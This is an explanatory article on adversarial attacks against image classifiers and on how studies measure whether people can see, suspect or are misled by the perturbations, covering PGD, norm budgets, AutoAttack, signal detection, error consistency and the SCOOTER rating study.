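# Measuring the Gap Between Human Perception and Model Robustness Under Adversarial Attack

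## Adversarial attacks and the role of human perception

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change is a faint pattern of noise over the whole picture. The network labels the original photograph "bear" and the altered one "truck", while a person sees a bear in both.

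The last part of that description is a claim about people, which researchers assumed rather than tested for most of the field's history. In a smaller body of work, researchers test it by showing the same altered inputs to people and models and measuring the human–model gap, the difference between their responses. The results matter to engineers, whose robustness scores mean little if people no longer give the altered inputs their original labels, and to vision scientists, who want to know how closely neural networks resemble human vision.

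### How an attack works

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so a 32×32 image holds 3,072 numbers and a 224×224 image holds 150,528. The classifier converts its scores into probabilities and outputs the most probable category. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct category a low probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

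A gradient attack turns this procedure around. The weights stay fixed. The attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small nudge in each pixel value, and nudges the pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so each pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. They argued that such a small change can be enough because its effects add up across pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction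 of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

Most later work repeats the step many times. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and then projects the result back into the budget:

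xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

When the budget limits each pixel separately, the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value inside it. Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the usual 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. Its permitted range is 92 to 108. If the attack starts the pixel at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

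An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, so the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen category instead of raising it for the correct one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used targeted attacks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network choose a given label, and in one set of photographs the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

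All of these attacks are white-box attacks, meaning they need the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can query the model and observe its outputs, or compute the attack on another model, since attacks often transfer at least partly. When Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one classifier and tested them on others, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of classifiers. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single noise pattern could mislead a network on most photographs and also work on other networks.

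Adversarial studies of people must rely on transfer because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels. Researchers instead compute the perturbation on a guide model and show participants the perturbed images.

### Norms, budgets and how to convert them

Studies set the budget using different norms, which are measures of a perturbation's size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary geometric length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

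The two norms are easy to convert once the image size is known. If all n pixel values change by the full ℓ∞ budget ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is ε√n, the largest that budget allows. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74 for a 32×32 colour image, where √n is 55.4, and about 12.2 for a 224×224 colour image, where √n is 388. Dividing an ℓ2 norm by √n gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, so an ℓ2 change of 30 on the larger image averages 30/388, or about 20/255.

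The first four rows below show budgets used in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand categories.

| Images | Stated budget | In the other norm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | ℓ2 of at most 1.74 |
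| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | ℓ2 of 0.5 | average of 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | ℓ∞ of 4/255 | ℓ2 of at most 6.1 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | ℓ2 of 3 | average of 2.0/255 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | ℓ2 of 30 | average of about 20/255 |

The averages need careful interpretation because an ℓ2 budget sets no separate limit on the change to each pixel. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 30 could spread it thinly over the picture or use it all to turn a black patch of about 17×17 pixels white. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 19, whereas the goldfinch was still visible after they added random noise of the same norm.

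Differences in notation can also mislead readers, since papers may write the same perturbation size as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ε as 0.007 in their ImageNet demonstration, which was one step of an 8-bit image in their network's units but would be nearly two steps on a 0-to-1 scale.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The main defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote this adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

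min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version with their one-step attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets a network could overfit to the one-step attack and remain defenceless against PGD, so they trained on PGD images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. It was less accurate on ordinary images than a conventionally trained network of the same design, scoring 87.3% compared with 95.2%. Transferred attacks were less effective against it. Its accuracy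 was 50.0% under seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy.

The 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A stronger attack can only lower this figure, so a weak one overstates the model's robustness. For years, researchers tested their own defences with attacks they had tuned themselves. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to replace these with a set of four attacks whose settings are fixed. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they use. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, and Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

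Using several different attacks mattered. On one defence whose designers had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack, the PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.5%, while the other PGD variant reduced it to zero. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of 49 models, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74% on CIFAR-10 under this stricter test.

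### The claim about people

Robust accuracy compares the model's answer on the altered image with the label of the original image. This is fair only if the original label still fits, which the procedure does not check. Tramèr and colleagues state the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes the human label, the category that people would give the image. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this shortcut in 2014, when they described adversarial training as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic that copies labels from nearby points.

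Whether the shortcut is safe depends on the budget. It fails when the budget is very large. Mądry and colleagues noted that an earlier study had reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, although an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. Even at the standard 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small study that people score only about 90% on AutoAttack images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their labels. If that estimate is right, their 74% should be compared with a figure closer to 90% than to 100%.

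An attack has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the human label changes and whether the model's answer changes. The table assumes that the model was right about the original image.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Human label kept** | Correct: both are stable | Oversensitivity |
| **Human label changed** | Excessive invariance | Correct if the model moves to the new human label |

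Oversensitivity is the familiar failure, in which a model changes its answer to an attacked image that people still give the original label. Such an image is a valid adversarial image. Excessive invariance is the reverse failure, in which the model keeps its answer even though people now see something else in the image or can no longer recognise it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe oversensitivity as too much response to changes that are irrelevant to the task, and excessive invariance as too little response to changes that are relevant. They also built images that look to people like quite different things but for which a network gives identical probabilities across all thousand ImageNet categories.

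Oversensitivity and excessive invariance are separate failures, and fixing one does not fix the other. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It is never oversensitive, because no perturbation can change its answer, but it is useless. A standard benchmark cannot detect milder versions of this problem, because it scores perturbed inputs against their original labels. A model therefore earns a point for keeping its old answer after the human label has changed and loses one for following the human label.

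### How "imperceptible" entered the definition

In early work on adversarial examples in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues called their perturbations imperceptible and reasoned that a small perturbation cannot change an object's category. They supported this with sample pictures and did not test it on people. The claim was plausible for those pictures, since the average change on their ImageNet examples was 0.0065, under 2/255. Goodfellow and colleagues then justified the budget without reference to eyesight, arguing that a classifier should ignore any change too small for an 8-bit image to store. But their digit experiments used a budget of 0.25, far above that threshold, and there they relied on the remark that human observers can read such images without difficulty. This is a much weaker claim than saying that people cannot see the change.

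*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), an early study with human participants, conflates recognizing an altered digit with not noticing the alteration. In its experiment, 349 online participants judged whether altered MNIST images were digits, and which digits. They correctly identified 95% of unaltered digits, about 90% when the attack had changed fewer than roughly 14% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. The paper concludes that humans cannot perceive the perturbation. The data do not support this, because participants could have recognized a digit while noticing the changes, and they never had to say whether they noticed any.

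In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote that they chose the set of permitted perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and left better notions of similarity to future research. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that researchers had narrowed a broad idea, any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, to small perturbations of correctly handled images, using norms as a proxy for perception. They noted that the perturbations in recent papers were usually large enough to see, and doubted that attackers needed invisibility. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated filter, but viewers will accept odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight.

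Direct checks have counted against the strong claim that people cannot see adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to reliably fool networks made robust by adversarial training or similar methods. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) collected more than 30,000 annotations on 20 attacks and found most of the attacks visible. The weaker claim, that the perturbations do not mislead people, is also open to question. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report evidence against the assumption that people are immune.

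*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, still introduces adversarial examples as pairs that seem identical to the human eye. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work on attacks without a norm limit, such as recolouring an object, which have no budget that could guarantee invisibility. Many of the papers did not check image quality, and others relied on automated scores alone. *SCOOTER*'s own definition includes human judgements. It requires that the most common human label be the same for the original and the altered image, that the model's answer differ from that label, and that people's average rating of how modified the altered images look be within a stated tolerance of their rating for real ones.

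## Choosing what to ask people and how to score the answers

Before testing whether an attacked image still "looks the same" to people, researchers have to define the phrase. It can mean that people cannot see any change, that they do not suspect tampering, that they still give the original label, or that the attack does not push them towards the model's wrong answer. Each claim needs its own experiment, and the same image can pass one test and fail another.

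### One image, four answers

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat on a sofa so that a network labels it "dog". The attack leaves a faint ripple on the cushions. People who see the original and altered photographs side by side soon spot the ripple, so the change is visible. People who see only the altered photograph mistake the ripple for the weave of the fabric and rate the picture as genuine, and they all answer "cat" when asked to name the animal.

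Finally, the researcher shows people two altered copies of the image and asks which looks more like a dog. One copy contains the attack, and the other contains a control perturbation, a change of the same size without the adversarial structure. If 55% of people choose the attacked copy, rather than the 50% expected if they had no preference, the attack has shifted their choices towards the model's error, even though nobody would call the animal a dog.

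Other changes to the same photograph would give other combinations. A bright sticker in the corner would be obvious and suspicious but might not change the label. Skilfully repainting the cat as a dog would change the label without arousing suspicion.

| Question | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: can people see a change? | Side-by-side detection: the participant picks the altered version | Share correct (chance is 50%) or d′ |
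| Suspicion: do people think someone tampered with the image? | Rating: the participant sees one image and rates how modified it looks | Average rating, compared with the average for unaltered images |
| Label: do people still give the original answer? | n-way naming: the participant picks one of n categories | Share choosing the original label (chance is 1/n) |
| Pull: does the attack move people towards the model's answer? | Two-option comparison: the participant picks the image that looks more like the model's wrong category | Share choosing the attacked image (no pull gives 50%) |

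If people cannot tell the two versions apart side by side with unlimited time, the attack is very unlikely to affect their ratings, labels or comparisons under worse conditions. But being able to tell the versions apart does not mean that the attack affects those answers, as the cat photograph shows.

In a naming task, the researcher must also decide whether participants may decline to answer. If they may not, people who can't tell what an image shows have to guess, and the researcher cannot distinguish images that people see as something else from images they no longer recognise. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) let participants choose from ten mammals or abstain, and collected 134 answers for each cropped or corrupted picture. The human label for each of these pictures is a distribution, for instance 70% "zebra" and 30% abstentions. For adversarial images, however, the dataset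 reuses the original photograph's label, which assumes that the attack did not change how people would label the image.

### How the threat decides which question matters

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five cases by what each attacker is free to submit to the model. Each case requires a different question for people, or no question at all.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Question for people |
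|---|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | No compelling example found | Visibility |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A compromising picture of a particular person, posted past a filter | Label: is it clearly still that person? |
| Any input that seems real | A television advert with sound that makes a voice assistant unlock a door | Suspicion |
| Any input that carries certain content | An image that delivers a spam advertisement | Label: does the content come across? |
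| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | None |

The empty place in the first row is central to their argument. In 2018 they looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that people can't see, and found no convincing example. Making an attack harder to notice often helps the attacker, who can then deny it or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change will make a visible one or start from a different input. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

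They also showed that a defence against small changes may help little. They tested a handwritten-digit network that had so far withstood attacks within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 by drawing a single line across each digit at a random angle. The attacker needed a median of six tries to cause an error. A second attack, which changed only background pixels, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Both attacks were designed to keep the digit readable, however visible the changes were.

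A good reply to this argument is that people still define what counts as an error. A network that labels a scribbled-over 8 as a "3" is wrong only if people still read it as an 8. If the attacker can make only small changes, researchers can keep the original label, but if large changes are allowed, someone has to look at the images. The argument therefore weakens the case for measuring whether people can see the changes, but makes it more important to ask them what the altered image shows. The reply doesn't always hold outside perception. For example, malware is malicious if it runs and does harm, whatever anyone thinks it looks like.

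Pull has no row in the table because these attackers aim only to fool the model. Pull matters mainly to vision scientists, because an error shared by people and models would be evidence that they process images in similar ways, and to anyone worried that altered images could influence people directly.

### Separating sensitivity from a readiness to say "altered"

Some participants call an image altered at the slightest doubt, and others hardly ever do. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychophysics (the experimental study of perception), corrects for this with two rates. The hit rate H is the share of altered images that a participant calls altered. The false-alarm rate F is the share of unaltered images that the same participant calls altered. Sensitivity is then

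d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose Anna has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, while Ben has 0.70 and 0.20. Anna's d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and Ben's is 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.36. Ben catches fewer altered images but is slightly better at telling them from unaltered ones. A study that reported only hits would wrongly rank Anna above Ben. A participant who guesses has an expected d′ of about zero, however often they answer "altered".

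A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a response to the count and one trial to the total before dividing.

Side-by-side detection largely avoids the problem, because one of the two images is always altered and the participant has to choose. If P is the proportion correct, d′ = √2 · z(P), which puts the result on the same scale. A d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct.

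### Curves, thresholds and lapses

A test at a single perturbation size gives a single number, which may sit near chance or near perfection and so tell the researcher little. Testing several sizes gives a psychometric curve, a plot of responses against the size of the perturbation. For a detection task the usual form is

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · G(x)

where x is the perturbation size, P(x) the expected proportion correct, γ the proportion correct by pure guessing and λ the shortfall from perfect performance that remains even at very large sizes. G rises from 0 to 1. A common choice is the Weibull function, G(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β), in which β sets the steepness and α is the threshold. At x = α, G is 0.63. With two options and λ = 0.02, the participant is then correct on 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.63, or about 80%, of trials. For naming, where accuracy falls as the perturbation grows, 1 − G(x) takes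 the place of G(x).

Thresholds let researchers express the human–model gap as a ratio. If a model's naming accuracy fell halfway to chance at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 and people's did so at 30/255, people would tolerate a perturbation 30 times as large. The comparison only makes sense if both accuracy curves use the same images, norm and threshold definition.

The λ term accounts for lapses, when people blink, press the wrong key or stop paying attention. If the fit assumes 100% accuracy on easy images, a few such mistakes will distort the whole curve. Very easy trials show how often lapses happen.

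We can correct a single accuracy figure with the same reasoning. Suppose a participant in a 16-way naming task answers at random on 4% of trials. Observed accuracy is then 0.96 times the accuracy on attentive trials, plus 0.04/16 from lucky guesses, so an observed accuracy of 90% implies (0.90 − 0.0025)/0.96, or 93.5%, on attentive trials. Models have no such lapses, and without the correction researchers would count human inattention as an effect of the attack.

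### Whether people and models fail on the same images

Two observers with equal accuracy may make their mistakes on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of the overlap, which they called error consistency. It applies Cohen's κ, an older statistic for agreement between raters, to a record of whether each observer was right or wrong on each image. If a person has accuracy p₁ and a model p₂, and their errors are unrelated, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

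c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency compares the observed share, c_obs, with this chance level:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If a person is right on 90% of images and a model on 80%, they would agree on 74% by chance (0.72 + 0.02). If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. Out of 100 images, both are then right on 75 and both wrong on 5, compared with 72 and 2 if their errors were unrelated. So 80% agreement can mean only three more shared errors than chance would produce.

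κ is 1 for identical patterns of success and failure, 0 for unrelated ones and negative when the errors avoid each other. But unequal accuracies limit it. The person and the model in the example cannot agree on more than 90% of images, so their κ cannot exceed 0.62.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ more intuitively by imagining a model that copies the person's result on some share of the images and responds independently on the rest. κ equals the share copied when the model and the person are equally accurate, but otherwise it also depends on the mismatch between their accuracies. In the example above, a κ of 0.23 corresponds to copying on a third of the images.

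κ has two serious weaknesses for adversarial images. First, it is zero whenever one observer is always right or always wrong and the other gets some images right and some wrong. Many studies keep only the images that fooled the model, so the model's accuracy is zero and κ is useless. Small perturbations cause a similar problem because people may get nearly everything right. Second, κ ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. If a person calls the cat a fox and a model calls it a dog, they count as agreeing, so κ cannot measure pull.

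The best-known use of error consistency (κ), now mainly of historical interest, is *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The study tested 90 people in a laboratory on 17 sets of unusual but non-adversarial images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. It recorded 85,120 trials and ran 52 models on the same images. The best models of the time already matched or beat human accuracy on most of the sets. However, people tended to fail on the same images as other people, and models on the same images as other models, with much less overlap between the two groups. The gap remained in *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark of distorted images, which reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

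Earlier studies often left out the uncertainty of such values, which readers need to judge how far to trust them. Klein and colleagues estimated it by bootstrapping. They drew trials at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample was as large as the old one, recomputed κ, and repeated this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting κ values formed the confidence interval. In their simulations, this interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the size of the human–machine difference in the 2021 data.

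Their reanalysis of those data supported the main conclusion that people agreed with one another more than models agreed with people. The ranking of models was less certain, because each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. Any of the top ten models on Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain, could have been second-best on this measure.

They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy near 75%, with 90% as the upper limit. A study of attacks could bring accuracy closer to that range by using larger perturbations and keeping the images on which the attack failed.

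### How many trials a small effect needs

Effects on people can be small, and a small departure from 50% takes a great many trials to establish. Suppose that an attack makes people choose the attacked image 52% of the time. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power), the approximate number of independent trials is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

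The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice at 50%, and 0.02 is the effect size. Because the effect size is squared, halving it quadruples the number of trials. Telling 55% from 50% takes only about 780 trials.

If 49 people each complete 100 trials, the resulting 4,900 answers are usually not independent, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the required number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With 100 trials per person, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the requirement, from 4,900 to about 9,750. Answers to the same image are correlated too, so thousands of responses to a dozen photographs mostly give information about those photographs.

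A study too small to detect an effect cannot show that there is none. Supporting that claim requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin set in advance.

Counting how many participants agree with a network more often than chance can also hide how weak their agreement is. In one experiment by Zhou and Firestone, participants saw noise-like images that a network confidently labelled as objects, and chose among 48 labels. 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, against a chance level of 2%. Agreement above chance was therefore widespread but weak. The original rule counted anyone with at least two matches out of 48 and half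 of those with one, so it would have counted 45% of participants even if they had all chosen labels at random.

### Giving people and models the same test

A difference in scores may come from the test rather than the observers. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does in a particular test. For example, babies drop toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. He argues that researchers should allow for this distinction when they compare people with machines, by giving each the other's limitations or, where that is impossible, by adapting the task to each.

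It is easy to overlook how much the answer options constrain responses. An ImageNet classifier must choose from a thousand labels and cannot answer "a swirl of grey lines", as a person would. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues gave people 16 broad categories and translated the models' thousand labels into the same 16. When participants see only a few labels, the choice of alternatives also matters. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten noise-like images with four options each, one of which was the network's label. People chose that label 49.8% of the time when the other three were random, but only 28.5% of the time, against 25% by chance, when the researchers had picked alternatives with similar visual features. Much of the apparent agreement had therefore come from people ruling out implausible options.

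Viewing time has no exact counterpart in a model that processes each image once. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and then covered it with a noise pattern, to limit the feedback processing that such models lack. They acknowledged that people might have done better with more time. A brief flash is reasonable for comparing early visual processing, but a study of whether an attack would get past a security guard should let people look for as long as a guard could.

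Resolution matters most for faint perturbations, because a model receives the exact pixel values while a person sees only what the screen can display and the eye can resolve. Firestone notes that some perturbations are too small to change even one step of an 8-bit display, so the participant sees the original image. Viewing distance has a similar effect. In the laboratory of Geirhos and colleagues, a 224-pixel image spanned three degrees of the visual field, or about 75 pixels per degree. At that size, a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has about 37 cycles per degree, which is finer than the roughly 30 that standard 20/20 eyesight resolves. An online participant may sit closer or enlarge the picture, so a study should at least control or record the display size. It should also save the altered image in the form that people will see, then run the model on that version.

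Matching every physical detail can itself make a comparison unfair. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) revisits an experiment in which researchers shrank or blurred cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise them, then measured the drop in recognition at the last step. This procedure selected crops at the edge of human recognition, and machine-vision algorithms were tested on the same crops. The drop was 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for the algorithms, which suggested that people depend on critical features in a way that machines do not. When Funke and colleagues let a network find its own smallest recognisable crops, its recognition failed just as abruptly, with a drop of 0.99, although it relied on different details.

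People also get tired and bring knowledge from outside the task, and *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends designing the human test to account for such differences. Rest breaks help, as does showing each participant the images in a new random order. If the order were fixed, errors caused by fatigue near the end could be mistaken for errors caused by particular images.

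Adversarial studies also favor people because the attack targets the guide model's weak points and affects people only if it transfers to them. None of these measures removes that imbalance. A fairer comparison is between people and a second model that the attacker did not use. If people resist the attack and the second model does not, the difference is harder to attribute to the choice of target.

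## Testing whether people can see the attack

SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues' protocol for attacks without a norm limit, tests whether people who see an altered image on its own suspect that someone has modified it. An attack can pass this test more easily than a side-by-side comparison, so one that fails it would almost certainly fail the comparison too.

### How the SCOOTER study works

SCOOTER compares people's ratings of altered images with their ratings of real images from the same collection. Many ImageNet photographs are small, dim or yellowish, and an altered image only has to look as genuine as they do.

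Fazlija and colleagues recruited people who reported fluent English and normal colour vision through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. They paid about £9 an hour for an 18-minute session. Participants first took a colour-vision test, because many unrestricted attacks work by changing colours. The test had five pictures of coloured dots, which might form a digit, and a single mistake ended the session. One picture contained no digit, and many people failed because they never chose "I don't see a digit", so the test also removed some people who read carelessly.

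Participants next took a comprehension check. They read that filters, recolouring, added noise and unusually sharp edges all count as modification, and that real indoor photographs can have odd colours. They then saw six pairs of images, each with one real photograph and one that the researchers had edited by hand, and had to pick out the edited one in at least five pairs. The researchers used an ordinary photo editor so that participants would not learn the traces of any particular attack.

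In the main task, each participant rated 106 images, one at a time and in random order, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were real photographs from a pool of 2,966, and 50 came from a single attack. The other six were attention checks. Three were so badly corrupted that no attentive person would call them real, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more of these checks was excluded.

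The researchers invited 128 people to the first experiment and kept 74. Among those lost, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 left early or had technical trouble. For the last four experiments, the published counts add up to more people than the researchers invited, so it is unclear exactly how many were lost.

The participants probably noticed more than someone scrolling through photographs on a phone would. The comprehension check keeps people who can spot edits, the study's title was a question about how good they were at it, and a leaderboard rewarded correct ratings. In one experiment, Fazlija and colleagues also admitted seven people who had got only four pairs right. Including them moved the average rating of attacked images from −1.67 to −1.65 and that of real images from 0.92 to 0.89. These shifts are small, but seven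 people out of 68 could not have moved the averages far.

Because ratings from the same person or of the same image tend to resemble each other, the analysis uses a linear mixed-effects model, which gives each person and each image an adjustment of its own. In its simplest form it is

rating = b₀ + b₁ · attacked + person + image + error

Here "attacked" is 1 for an attacked image and 0 for a real one, so b₁ is the average difference the attack makes. The person term accounts for people who suspect everything, and the image term for photographs that look strange to everyone.

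### Why "no significant difference" does not show invisibility

A non-significant difference between the two averages does not show that an attack is invisible. Suppose a few people rate a few images, and real images score 0.5 points higher than attacked ones, with a standard error of 0.3. The difference is not significant (p is about 0.10), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with no gap or a gap of more than a full point. If a non-significant result were enough to call an attack invisible, researchers could reach that conclusion more easily by collecting less data.

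An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. With SCOOTER's margin of 0.2 rating points, the researcher has to reject two claims: that real images score at least 0.2 higher than attacked ones, and that attacked images score at least 0.2 higher than real ones. This is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. If d is the average rating of real images minus that of attacked images, and SE is its standard error, the two test statistics are

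t_lower = (d + 0.2) / SE  and  t_upper = (0.2 − d) / SE

In a large sample, both must exceed about 1.645 to reject the two claims at the 5% level. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for d must lie entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. The following invented results show how the two kinds of test can disagree.

| Gap d | SE | t_lower | t_upper | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
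| 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 0.01 to 0.99 | Not significant | Not shown |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.08 | 1.25 | −0.15 to 0.25 | Not significant | Not shown |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 4.17 | 2.50 | −0.05 to 0.15 | Not significant | Shown |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Significant | Shown |

The second and third rows have the same gap, but only the more precise study can establish equivalence. In the last row, people rate attacked images slightly lower, and the study is large enough to detect the difference, but it is smaller than the margin.

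The result then depends on the margin. Fazlija and colleagues based theirs on their first three experiments. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each experiment and measured how much the average rating of real images varied between groups. In the widest case, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around an average of 0.92, so they chose a margin of ±0.2. This margin reflects how much groups of raters differ, but nobody has shown that a gap of 0.2 is too small to matter to a viewer or an attacker.

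An average can also hide a few obvious failures. Suppose that one attacked image in 25 drops four points, from "definitely real" to "definitely modified", while the others score the same as real photographs. The average gap is then 4/25, or 0.16, and the attack could pass even though 4% of its images are rated "definitely modified".

### How people rated the attacks

None of the six attacks came close to passing. Three change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each of the 346 people who completed the study rated only one attack. An attack's success rate is the share of the 2,966 photographs for which it fooled the target network. The gaps are calculated from unrounded averages.

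| Attack | What it does | People | Success rate | Real images | Attacked images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 74 | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colourisation network | 61 | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolours regions using realistic colour ranges | 61 | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Edits the image's code inside a diffusion model | 50 | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
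| AdvPP | Generates a version meant to keep the original's content | 50 | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Searches a diffusion model's codes for a similar image | 50 | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

AdvPP did best, with an average rating between "unsure" and "probably modified". Its gap of 1.1 is still more than five times the margin. It fooled the network on only 241 photographs, and people rated only those.

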